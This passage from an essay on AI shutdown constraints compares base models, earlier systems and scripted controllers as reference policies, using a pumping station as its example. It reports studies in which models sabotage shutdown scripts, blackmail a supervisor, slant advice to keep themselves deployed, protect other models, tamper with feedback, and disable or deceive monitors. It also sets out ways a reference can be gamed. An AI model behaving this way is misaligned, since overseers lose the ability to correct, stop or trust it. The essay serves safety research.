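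Huang and Cai also looked at which questions a model gives way on. After allowing for questions where the model wavers without any pressure, they tested how well other models' patterns predicted those of six finished models. The base model's pattern removed at most 15% of the remaining prediction error, while that of a checkpoint from late in the finished model's own training removed 85% to 98%. An agent and its base model could therefore give way equally often but on quite different questions. If the agent happened to give way on questions about faults, only a case-by-case comparison would reveal it.

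*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) looked for the parts of a finished Llama model that produce agreement and checked the same parts in its base model. In one group, the ten strongest parts had an average effect of 0.116 in the finished model and 0.051 in the base model. Training seems to have strengthened an effect that was already present.

### Base models and the wish to stay on

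A base model could also write pleas on its own behalf. The 2022 study included multiple-choice questions about survival, which researchers still use. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) explains that each question has two options, and the score is how often the model picks the one that favours its continued operation. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports that, in the original study, models expressed more preference for avoiding shutdown the more RLHF training they had. That would favour using a base model as the reference. But picking an answer is very different from writing something that changes an overseer's mind, and the Qwen3.5 paper adds that such choices don't demonstrate a motive.

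Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared four base models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed mainly in how much text about AI they were trained on. They told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two options. The bad option was an action that would help an AI system pursue many possible goals, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources.

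| Training text | Chose the bad option | Same, on questions without matching synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well | 9% | 6% |

The scenarios also cover deception, sycophancy and power-seeking, so these rates don't measure shutdown avoidance specifically. But they show how much a base model's behaviour can depend on a small part of its training data. The difference remained after fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the first model still chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the last.

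The label "AI assistant" in the prompt probably matters too. A base model continuing a report by a human operator has less reason to draw on stories about computers that don't want to be switched off. A developer who uses a base model as the reference should keep the prompt fixed as well as the model, and read a large sample of the reports it produces. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) has a working definition of verbal resistance that could serve as a checklist. It covers pleading, bargaining, trying to delay the decision, playing on the user's guilt, asking the user to argue against the shutdown, and asking for backups or copies.

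### Earlier systems that resist shutdown

When the reference is an earlier AI system, the overseers have a record of its behavior. The obvious candidates are assistants that companies released in the last year or two. Researchers have tested many of these for shutdown resistance, and the assistants often did poorly.

The best-known test is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), and Thorstad describes it in some detail. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and a model had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned the model that running the command again would trigger a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

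An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the resistance rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to comply even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

These models got around the shutdown script without trying to change anyone's mind. A constraint on the overseers' decision wouldn't cover that, because the overseers had already decided. Suppose the developers instead compare how often the station actually stops under the agent and under the reference. If the overseers order shutdown in 20% of weeks and the reference blocks nine orders out of ten, the station stops in 2% of weeks. With a tolerance of 0.02, an agent could block every order and pass. If an instruction to comply reduces the reference's blocking to 2% of orders, the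 station stops in 19.6% of weeks, and the agent passes only if the station stops in at least 17.6%.

The same earlier system can therefore be a terrible reference or a fairly good one, depending on a sentence in its instructions, so the reference policy has to include those instructions.

### What the resistance shows

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), at Google DeepMind, argued that the models were mostly confused about what the user wanted. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately ran the command that would shut it down. They then varied the instructions, with 1,000 runs of each version:

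- With no mention of shutdown in the instructions, Gemini complied in 7% of runs.
- When the instructions said in advance that a shutdown message might come and that it should comply, it did so in 84%.
- When they said that this took priority over everything else, and that complying meant continuing to run the command, it did so in 100%.

Compliance stayed at 100% when the instructions added that someone would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs with the clarified instructions. All three models always obeyed the shutdown order when it came only after they had submitted their answers. Gemini's written reasoning often included speculation that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

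Thorstad uses these results to argue against drawing large conclusions from Schlatter and colleagues' test. He points out that nothing harmful would have happened if the models had kept running, that the test was one study of one task, and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one of the thirteen models.

A model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is doing what the theory of the shutdown problem predicts, even if it does not value survival for its own sake. Researchers on both sides of the dispute largely accept that the drive to finish the task explains the behaviour, but they disagree about what follows. One side sees the problem as manageable if developers can always state the right priorities in advance. The other replies that clear instructions help only where somebody foresaw the conflict, and that more capable models will find more ways for shutdown to interfere with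 a task.

A developer can choose a reference for the pumping station without settling this, but should consider that the models obeyed most readily when they had finished their work, and pumping water is never finished. An earlier system in that job would always be in the situation that produced the resistance, so its shutdown instructions need to be very clear.

### Earlier systems that argue for themselves

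The maths test gives little evidence of how an earlier system would affect the overseers' decision. A case that Thorstad takes from Anthropic's report on Claude 4 is more relevant. In an experiment, the model could work out from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. If a reference would do this, the resulting *r* is very low, and an agent that frightened its overseers as much would pass.

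Slanted advice is more likely than blackmail to go unnoticed, and Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) found a lot of it in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They generated 1,000 scenarios in which a company must choose between a deployed AI system and a replacement that scores slightly better on average. Each model gave advice twice from the same scores, once as the deployed system and once as the replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the deployed system when it was in that role but switching when it was in the role of the replacement.

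Of the 23 models, 13 did this in more than 40% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 3.5%, and a version of Grok 4 had the highest, at 77.7%. Models in the deployed role often brought up switching costs and operational risks that the scenario didn't mention, but dismissed the same costs in the other role. They did so most when the replacement was less than two percentage points better, where the right answer is debatable. Letting a model reason at length usually lowered the rate. For Qwen3-30B, it was 76.6% in the ordinary version and 33.2% in the reasoning version.

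The researchers call this self-preservation, but a model might also score high by arguing for whichever system it was told to represent, without any special attachment to staying on. This makes little difference to the overseers, because either way the advice they receive favours the system giving it. The differences between neighbouring versions are probably the most useful result for someone choosing a reference. GPT-5.1 scored 20.3% and its successor, GPT-5.2, scored 61.3%, so overseers who decided to use "the previous model" could get very different references depending on when they chose.

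Such advice need not contain a lie. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model that researchers fine-tuned to treat its continued operation as worth preserving. In one test, a user repeatedly asked it for a short incident note and said they didn't want a pitch. The model still recommended keeping itself available during a migration, citing the experience it had built up and the risks of the transition. A judge model scored this 8 out of 10 for self-preservation but found no refusal or deception. At the pumping station, checking whether each sentence in the reports is true would not catch such advice.

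An earlier system may also slant its reports in favour of other systems. In April, Fortune (2026) covered research from the University of California in which models acted to protect other models from being shut down, and did so more when they had information that other models existed. If the pumping station has a maintenance agent, the old system's reports about that agent could be too favourable.

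### How far a conversation can move people

Slanted reports matter only if overseers respond to them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how strongly people respond to AI persuasion, though none of its experiments involved a shutdown decision. In the first experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI model trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

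Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved agreement by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have said narrowed the gap but did not close it. Among people who had initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group that person belonged to.

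Suppose the overseers start 30% of weeks wanting to stop the pumping station, and a system that argues against stopping changes their minds at these rates. The probability of shutdown would fall to about 16% with an AI persuader, and to between 20% and 23% with a human one. The real effects could be much smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade, which is not the purpose of a status report, and trained operators with instruments in front of them differ from online volunteers discussing policy. Still, the calculation suggests that a capable earlier system *could* bring much more influence with it than a human operator would.

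The AI models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per message, against 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held them to human length and speed, the number of claims fell to about 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and people were largely unable to tell when their partner was making things up. Developers could therefore limit the length of both the reference's reports and the agent's. A 50-word limit is easy to enforce, but it also leaves less room for an honest account of a fault.

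The persuasion also affected behaviour. In another experiment, after a conversation, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence relative to the control group, and an AI model raised it by 21.3 pence.

Among people the researchers contacted again after 5 to 10 months, the AI models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. But a single conversation is a poor model of an overseer who gets a report every week, because each report can renew the effect of the last.

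### Scripted controllers

A scripted controller sends only the messages that its programmers wrote, so its influence is much easier to work out. If the script sends message *m* with probability *P*(*m*), and the overseers order shutdown with probability *s*(*m*) after reading it, then

*r* = Σ *P*(*m*) *s*(*m*)

where the sum runs over all the messages. The developers can get *P*(*m*) by running the script on past sensor readings, and *s*(*m*) by looking at what the overseers did each time they received that message. With a dozen messages this is quite manageable, especially if the developers do it separately for fault days and other days. A language model hardly ever writes the same report twice, so nobody has a record of how people respond to any particular one.

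A script can still have a large influence, for example through its alarm threshold. Suppose, as before, that the station has a fault on 10% of days, and that the programmers are choosing between a sensitive threshold and a strict one. People tend to respond less to alarms that have often been false, which human-factors researchers call the cry-wolf effect. For simplicity, assume that the share of alarms the overseers act on equals the share that have turned out to be real, and that they never stop the station without an alarm.

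| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm on fault days | 95% | 70% |
| Alarm on other days | 30% | 2% |
| Share of alarms that are real | 26% | 80% |
| Shutdown on fault days | 25% | 56% |
| Shutdown on other days | 8% | 2% |

The sensitive script detects more faults than the strict one but leads to fewer than half as many shutdowns on fault days. The programmers may well have chosen it out of caution. With a tolerance of 0.02, an agent judged against it would only have to keep the probability of shutdown on fault days at 23% or more, compared with 54% under the strict script. Real overseers won't follow this rule exactly, but anyone who adopts a script as the reference should check how people respond to its alarms as well as how many faults it detects.

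Defaults can matter as much as thresholds. Suppose the script asks an operator to take over whenever a reading is unclear. At night, 40% of these requests go unanswered, and operators order a stop in half of the rest. The station then stops after 30% of requests if the script keeps pumping when nobody replies, and after 70% if it stops the pumps instead. The default is set in one line of code, which anyone who reads the program can see.

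The wording of a routine message is easier to overlook. "No faults" and "No reading has crossed its alarm threshold" can describe the same data, but the first sounds more certain. Length may also have an effect, since a script that lists forty normal readings around one abnormal reading gives the overseers many reassuring facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicts persuasion in conversations about policy, and it would be worth testing whether this also holds for instrument readings.

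The worst problem with scripts arises when nobody has written a rule for the situation. Suppose a crack appears in the pump housing, where there is no sensor. The script goes on reporting that all readings are normal, and the overseers order shutdown with probability 0.03. An agent with a camera notices the crack, and an honest report would raise the probability to 0.5. The two-sided constraint forbids that report. The one-sided constraint allows it but also lets the agent say nothing, because the script would not have reported the crack either. Under either constraint, the overseers may never learn of the crack.

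### What overseers can see and what they are used to

The three kinds of reference have different weaknesses, and it's hard to find one that does well on everything.

| | Base model | Earlier system | Scripted controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of its influence | Low; someone has to read a large sample of its reports | Moderate; there are records, but slanted advice can look like ordinary advice | High; people can read every message and rule, though they still have to measure reactions |
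| New situations | Writes something plausible, which may be wrong | Often copes, but tests may not cover how it behaves | Says nothing, or says that all is normal |
| Overseers' habits | None have formed | Strong, and built around its particular way of reporting | Strong if it has run for a long time |

The script looks like the best choice for a station with a short list of known faults, because its main weakness seldom matters there. In a job where something new happens every week, such as research or software repair, a script would give no guidance most of the time. An earlier system with clear instructions about shutdown is probably the better choice there, as long as somebody has tested how it talks about its own replacement. A base model is harder to recommend by itself because, although its reports might be less flattering than a finished model's, they depend heavily on the training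 text and the prompt, and nobody has relied on them in a real job.

Habits make the comparison harder than it looks in the table. Overseers who have worked with one system for years may know that "minor wear" in its reports has never meant anything serious, and so hardly ever stop the station when they see the phrase. They would react differently to the same phrase from a base model, so the old system's records can't supply *s*(*m*) for the new one. The developers would have to find it by showing the base model's reports to people who had never seen them, and those people's reactions would change as they got used to the model.

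Even good records go out of date. Once the agent takes over, the overseers read its reports instead of the old system's. A year later they may have forgotten what the old alarms meant, or their judgement may have drifted, like the tastes of the recommender's users. The recorded *r* then describes the overseers as they were before the agent arrived. Putting the old system back in charge for a week every few months would keep the records and the overseers' habits fresher, but they would lose whatever the agent does better during those weeks.

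## Whether choosing a trusted reference is circular

A developer who prefers a strict alarm script to a sensitive one has already judged that some ways of influencing overseers are better than others. The non-interference constraint can't supply that judgement, because it only measures the agent against a reference that somebody has already picked. A critic could therefore argue that the constraint achieves nothing:

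1. The constraint lets the agent influence its overseers as much as the reference would, so passing it is reassuring only if the reference's own influence is acceptable.
2. To judge the reference's influence, the developer must either compare the reference with a further baseline or use a standard that needs no comparison.
3. A further baseline has its own influence on overseers, which the developer must judge in the same way, and this can go on forever.
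4. A standard that needs no comparison would work on the agent as well as on the reference, so the developer could apply it to the agent directly.
5. The reference is therefore either unjustified or unnecessary.

Suppose the pumping station's developer defends a script by saying that overseers who read the script's reports order shutdown about as often as overseers who inspect the pumps themselves. A critic can ask why those inspections are the right comparison, since a freshly painted pump room also affects people's judgement. If the developer says instead that the script reports every valve reading accurately, the obvious reply is to require accurate reports from the agent directly and drop the script.

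A reference can't justify itself, and the argument is right about that. But its conclusion is too strong, because a standard we could apply to the agent may be too slow or too vague to apply every week.

### Checking the reference once

An engineer can read a script with twelve messages in an afternoon and consider what each would lead an overseer to believe on a fault day and on an ordinary day, which makes 24 cases. The agent writes a new report every week, and its developers may retrain it every few months. To judge it by the same standard, someone would have to read every report, knowing the valve's true condition, for as long as the agent runs. Similarly, shops could in principle do without brass weights by sending every bag of flour to a laboratory, but testing their scales with a weight takes much less work. A script also can't behave differently while people are examining it.

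Comparing the agent with the script saves less work than the analogy with scales suggests. A scale compares two weights in a second, but comparing the agent with the script could take the 900 fault days calculated earlier. If the developers have to repeat this after every retraining, reading the reports might take less work. Overseers' reactions to the script can also change over time, so the developers may need to check the script more than once.

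Long observation is a weaker reason for trust than simplicity. An earlier system's good reputation comes partly from overseers who judged it by reading its own reports. If it played down faults, they would have seen few reasons to distrust it, so relying on their opinion would be circular. The developers need evidence that the system couldn't influence, such as the findings of maintenance crews who opened the valves. They can then check the reports against the valves instead of against other reports, which avoids a regress.

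### Trusting the reference about some things only

In arguing for staying close to a trusted person, Cohen and colleagues assume only that the person would avoid certain bad outcomes. The critic assumes much more, that the developer must approve of everything the reference does to overseers. The station's developer might be sure that a particular operator would never cut the line to the stop button and still think the operator's weekly notes are too cheerful.

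*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves a bound that suits this limited kind of trust. Roughly, if a bad event is extremely unlikely when a human demonstrator is in control, it remains unlikely when the paper's imitator takes over. The reverse need not hold, so the demonstrator may do things that the imitator would not.

Like the guarantee from a KL limit, this bound holds only if overseers respond to the same report the same way whoever wrote it. But they might skim a routine note from a program and read the same note carefully if it came from a colleague they know. Even a perfect imitation of the operator's notes could then change how often overseers order shutdown.

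A critic could reply that if the developer can name the bad outcome, the developer can forbid the agent to cause it. This works for a few obvious acts, but nobody could list every way to make a stop button useless. The developer's confidence in the operator also covers the ways nobody has thought of. The operator may have good reasons for never doing something, and those reasons count even if no one has written them down. This is probably the best answer to the objection that the reference is unnecessary.

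Limited trust can restrict the agent too much when the reference is only a model of the operator. Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator can rule out harmless acts as well as dangerous ones, and in an extreme case it could rule out everything, leaving the agent with no permitted policy. Limited trust also doesn't protect against slanted reports if the operator sometimes writes them.

### Stating the default openly

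Philosophers have run into the same difficulty in defining harm. According to the most widely accepted account, an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. To apply this account, one has to say what would have happened without the action.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm relative to a default action, which the definition takes as an input along with a causal model and a measure of how well off the person is. In the paper's main example, half of the patients with a disease die if nobody treats them. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so the survival rate is the same. If the default is no treatment, the first treatment harms nobody, but the second has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have lived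 without it.

Other questions call for other defaults. If a doctor neglects to give the standard treatment and the patient dies, the natural default is giving it, so the doctor has done harm. For a passer-by with no duty to the patient, the default is not acting, so a passer-by who does nothing has only failed to help.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An action harms someone only if it causes an outcome below that level, and the level depends on context. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Normally this does Robin no harm. But if Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs at the start of every season, he could reasonably expect them, so keeping them harms him. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default. They regard this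 as a strength because it makes clear exactly what people disagree about.

They also object that under Richens and colleagues' definition, the default action can never do harm. A doctor might follow the clinical guidelines and give a drug that causes a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the definition implies that the doctor did no harm, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that they never claimed the default was harmless. Any action is trivially harmless compared with itself, and to find the harm in this case one should use no treatment as the default instead.

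Neither group discusses shutdown, but their approach also applies to it. "The agent interfered" is then short for a longer statement, such as "the agent changed the overseers' decision compared with version 3 of the script, running since the start of the deployment". This deals with the worry that interference has no definite meaning until someone completes an endless series of comparisons. Two engineers who argue about a cheerful note might find they agree on every probability and differ only about the default.

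The script shows zero interference when compared with itself, however badly it misleads people, so that result doesn't show that it is a good reference. The developer still needs a reason for choosing it, and the caddy example suggests that the reason should come from what overseers are entitled to expect.

A developer could also follow Beckers and colleagues more closely and use a fixed rule instead of a reference policy, for example that overseers must order shutdown on at least 90% of days with a serious fault. Richens and colleagues' criticism of default levels applies to such a rule. In their example, Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve then gives him the same amount out of pity. Bob ends up no worse off than he expected to be, so a natural default level implies that Alice did no harm. Similarly, if the agent hides a fault but an alert mechanic phones the overseers, the overseers may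 still meet the 90% target, in which case the rule would not count what the agent did as interference.

### When the usual course of events is unjust

The usual course of events can be a poor reference, even though it is appealing because people can observe it. The philosopher Robert Nozick showed this in his essay *Coercion* (1969). Roughly, a threat makes the consequences of an action worse for someone than they would otherwise have been, and an offer makes them better. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats his slave every morning. One day the owner says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. Compared with what usually happens, this is an offer. But the slave should never have faced a beating, and compared with that, the owner is threatening him.

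Nozick therefore distinguishes the course of events that people normally expect from the one that morality requires. Where they differ, he suggests using whichever the person receiving the proposal prefers. The slave would prefer a life without beatings, so the owner's proposal counts as a threat.

A reference policy taken from existing practice can hide a threat in the same way. Suppose the station's old controller never mentioned valve faults, overseers stopped the station on only 5% of fault days, and the developer adopts this controller as the reference. The new agent then tells the overseers that it will report some of the faults if they give up their monthly inspection. They agree, and now stop the station on 20% of fault days, so the agent passes the one-sided constraint. It reports more than the old controller did, but the overseers were already entitled to hear about the faults.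 The agent is withholding information it owes them in order to get rid of an inspection.

Under Nozick's suggestion, the developer would ask which reference the overseers would prefer. This is a sensible test, though people who have worked with the old controller for years may not know what it lacks.

### Overseers as their own reference

Using the overseers as the reference also stops the regress. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has studied agents that can delegate a decision to a human adviser. An agent that always delegates provides a baseline. At the pumping station, *r* would be the probability that the overseers order shutdown if they made all the decisions and the agent only carried them out.

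Nobody then has to ask whether the reference influences the overseers too much, because the influence is their own. They already had the right to decide about shutdown, and the constraint exists to protect that right.

But an agent that delegates still has to tell people what they are deciding. It could write "The valve reads 7.2 and the normal limit is 6. What should I do?" or "There is a minor variation at the valve. Shall I continue?" People will probably let it continue more often if it asks the second question. So somebody has to fix the form of the questions in advance, which amounts to writing a small script. This is still an improvement, since a rule for displaying raw readings is easier to check than a script that draws conclusions from them.

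The workload can also affect *r*. People who set every pump speed themselves might notice faults that they would miss if they read only one note a week, which could make *r* so high that no useful agent would pass. Or they might become too tired to notice anything, and *r* could be so low that almost any agent would pass.

### The agent as its own reference

At the opposite extreme, the reference could be the agent's own current policy. Then *p* and *r* are equal by construction, so the measured interference is zero, and even an agent that blackmailed its overseers would pass. In the earlier example, where the agent lowered the probability of shutdown by 0.07 compared with silence, all 0.07 would count as inherited influence.

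Decoupled approval is useful even though it also relies on the agent's current policy. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes it as a way to train agents on human ratings that the agents could tamper with. At each step, the method draws two actions independently from the current policy. The agent carries out one, asks a supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

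Suppose overseers would give a full account of a fault 6 points and a cheerful note 4, but receiving a cheerful note puts them in a good mood that adds 5 points to any rating they give that week. In ordinary training, the cheerful note gets 9 points and the full account gets 6, so the agent learns to send cheerful notes. With decoupled approval, the report the agent asks about is chosen independently of the one it sends. If the agent currently sends each report half the time, the good mood adds an average of 2.5 points to both ratings, giving 8.5 for the full account and 6.5 for the cheerful note. The agent therefore learns to send the full account.

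Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples and could also move the blocks that recorded their ratings or rewards. An agent with standard training tampered in 78% of episodes. An agent trained with a penalty from a learned tampering detector found a way around the detector and tampered in 84%. One type of agent tampered in 18% when it learned from ratings of its own actions, and decoupling reduced that to 6%. An agent that couldn't reach its feedback during training also tampered in 6%, so the remaining cases were probably accidents.

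The proofs assume that tampering changes every rating in a given situation by the same amount. If cheerful notes make overseers fonder of such notes, only the ratings for those notes rise, to an average of 6.5 against 6 for the full account, and the agent wrongly learns to prefer cheerful notes. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering break this assumption.

Decoupled approval isn't empty, because the current policy only determines which actions the agent tries and asks about. The standard is the supervisor's approval, which the method applies directly to the agent, as the critic recommended. The method therefore depends on supervisors who know which reports deserve approval. If they preferred cheerful notes before the agent arrived, the agent would learn to send them.

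### Scoring actions as if the agent could refuse shutdown

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, also avoids choosing a trusted policy. The method takes a goal and changes it so that the agent has no reason to resist updates, meaning changes to its goal that people request through an approved channel. Shutdown counts as one kind of update. The method works as follows:

1. Each action comes with a free choice to accept or refuse any update that arrives.
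2. For each action, the developers predict how much reward the agent would eventually earn under the original goal if it refused.
3. The agent receives that prediction as its reward as soon as it chooses, whether or not it actually refuses, and it cares about nothing later.
4. It gets a small bonus for accepting.

Suppose a week of pumping is worth 10 points and disconnecting the stop button would lose the agent 0.5. If the agent can refuse updates without losing points, it gains nothing by disconnecting the button, so it scores 9.5 if it does and 10 if it leaves the button alone. The bonus then makes the agent choose to accept updates. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the new goal leads to the same actions as the original goal until someone sends an update, apart from the choice to accept.

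The method removes the agent's incentive to give anything up to avoid shutdown, but it doesn't penalize preventing shutdown when that requires no sacrifice. Hudson therefore recommends designing update channels so that disrupting them always requires at least a small sacrifice. This is hard to do with reports, since the agent may give up nothing by writing a misleading note instead of an honest one. As with the path-specific objective, the agent has no reason either to mislead its overseers or to inform them.

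Everything else about the original goal remains. If the agent can pump more water by cutting power to the room with the overseers' alarm panel, it will do so, even though it isn't trying to avoid shutdown. It might also do serious damage before anyone can send an update.

Hudson gave three language models programming tests that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the instructions mentioned that the models could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases. When Hudson instead gave them the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated in 92% of cases, because the original goal rewarded cheating. The experiment changed only the models' instructions, so it doesn't show what training with the transformed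 goal would do.

### A standard without a reference policy

If an adequate standard without a reference policy exists, the critic's argument becomes much more persuasive. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, offer a serious candidate, which they call shutdown instructability. It has three requirements:

- The agent is *obedient*, so it always shuts down when the human asks.
- It ensures that the human is *vigilant*. A vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, letting the agent continue has a lower expected value than stopping it. Asking too often is allowed.
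- It is *cautious*, which means that the expected value of shutting it down is never below zero.

Caution is meant to stop the agent from making itself indispensable. An agent could arrange the pumps so that stopping them would flood the town. Vigilant overseers would then let the agent continue even if it was doing a terrible job.

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent that meets all three requirements has an expected value of at least zero for the human. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the human asks for shutdown and the agent obeys. The agent therefore does at least as well on average as one that always stops, and caution ensures that always stopping has an expected value of at least zero.

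They contrast this with an agent that simply stops whenever it should. In their example, a chatbot manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what the user says. The outcome is good, but the user isn't in control and would be worse off if they decided that obedience was what mattered.

Carey and Everitt's definition drops the reference policy but requires the human to supervise the agent constantly and the agent to ensure vigilance with probability one. Checking either vigilance or caution requires knowing the human's true values. They point out that developers who knew those values could build an agent to pursue them and would have much less need for instructions. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human.

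Some comparisons also come back. Zero stands for a "neutral" level of value, which somebody has to choose. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives one option, counting an agent's performance as detrimental if it falls below the value people would get with no agent deployed. The neutral level then depends on a default course of events, including whatever people would have gone on doing for themselves. The methods Carey and Everitt suggest for caution include Krakovna and colleagues' future-task bonus, which needs a baseline policy to avoid rewarding interference.

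The definition of vigilance has a more serious gap, because overseers can meet it by choosing well given only the information they have. Suppose a day of normal pumping is worth 10, a day of pumping with a fault is worth −50, and a day switched off is worth 0. Faults occur on 10% of days, and the agent sends the same reassuring note every day. As far as the overseers can tell, letting it continue is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so they can leave it running and still count as vigilant. If the agent also obeys every order, it meets all three requirements while hiding every fault. With honest reports, the overseers would stop the station on fault days and the average would be 9.

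Carey and Everitt say that an agent which meets their requirements can't avoid shutdown by withholding information. That holds when continuing without the information is worse on average than stopping. If faults occurred on 20% of days, for example, continuing would be worth −2 on average, and vigilant overseers who received only the cheerful note would have to stop the station every day. The claim fails when faults are rare enough that continuing is better on average even without the information.

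Comparison with a scripted controller that reported each fault would expose this agent immediately, because on fault days overseers would often order shutdown under the script but never under the agent. Carey and Everitt's standard could catch the agent too if it also specified what overseers ought to know about the valves. The developers would then have to decide which readings to report, and how often, much as they would when writing the script.

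## How a reference policy can be gamed

Gaming a reference policy means passing the comparison without limiting influence on overseers as the comparison is meant to ensure. Developers can do this through their choice of reference. For example, a developer who writes the pumping station's script decides which valve readings it reports, and every reading left out makes the agent's test easier. Once the reference is in place, an agent can game it through its behaviour, even without planning to, because training reinforces whatever earns reward and still passes. Rules and outside checks can restrain a developer, but stopping an agent usually requires changing the comparison.

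### Picking a lenient reference

In the earlier example, the agent passed against the base model and failed against the earlier system and the script. A developer who privately tried all three could announce the base model as the reference and truthfully report a pass. More candidates make this easier. With a tolerance of 0.02, each reference covers a band of probabilities 0.04 wide, so 25 well-spaced references would cover everything from 0 to 1, and any agent would pass against one of them. Under the one-sided rule, the developer needs only the candidate that leads to the fewest shutdowns.

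Naming the reference in advance doesn't help much if its settings can still be changed. A language model's prompt and tools affect what it reports, just as instructions affected shutdown resistance. So does its temperature, which controls how random its choices are. Suppose a base model would write a full account of the sticking valve 30% of the time and a cheerful note 70% of the time, and treat each report as a single choice. With the earlier reactions to those reports, *r* is 0.185. Halving the temperature squares both probabilities before rescaling them, so the share of full accounts falls to 16% and *r* to 0.12. At a temperature of zero, the model always writes the cheerful note and *r* is 0.05, yet the developer can still truthfully say that the reference is the same model.

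The one-sided constraint has the same form as a non-inferiority trial in medicine, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by more than a set margin, and the two have a similar problem. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* points out that such a trial makes sense only if there is already good evidence for the existing treatment. Researchers usually learn little from comparing two experimental therapies.

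A developer can also choose an easy test. According to *Through the looking glass*, a trial that can't distinguish effective treatments from ineffective ones may produce a pass just because it finds no difference. A test of the pumping station's agent in weeks without faults would have this defect. The European Medicines Agency suggests including a placebo group where possible, so that researchers can compare both treatments with it. The developer could similarly include a report writer that always hides faults. If the test can't tell that writer from the reference, a pass doesn't show that the agent behaves like the reference.

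### Replacing the reference with each release

If developers compare each new version of an agent only with the previous one, small changes in the probability of shutdown can add up. Suppose the original script leads to shutdown with probability 0.24. The first agent lowers this to 0.22, which is within the tolerance, and becomes the reference for the second, which lowers it to 0.20. After ten versions the probability is 0.04. Every version has passed under either form of the constraint, but the total shift is 0.20. In general, *n* versions can move the probability by *n*ε.

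This can happen without anyone intending it. Developers keep the versions that pump the most water, and a version that stops less often will usually pump more, so the shifts are likely to be in the same direction. If each version instead shifted the probability by 0.02 in a random direction, the typical total shift after ten versions would be only about 0.06.

The closest measured case comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains language models on pairs of responses where people preferred one to the other. DPO rewards a model for making the preferred response more likely relative to a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before the training. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) instead updated the reference during training. In one experiment they replaced it with the current model every 32 steps,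 which raised the model's win rate from 18.2% to 27.7% on a general test of instruction-following judged by GPT-4.

Updating the reference also let models move further from the original policy. Gorbatovski and colleagues consider this beneficial when quality improves, and their models also did better than ordinary DPO models at the same distance from the original. That is good evidence that moving the reference can improve responses. But a shutdown constraint is meant to limit that distance, so a method that allows more of it is a poor example to follow.

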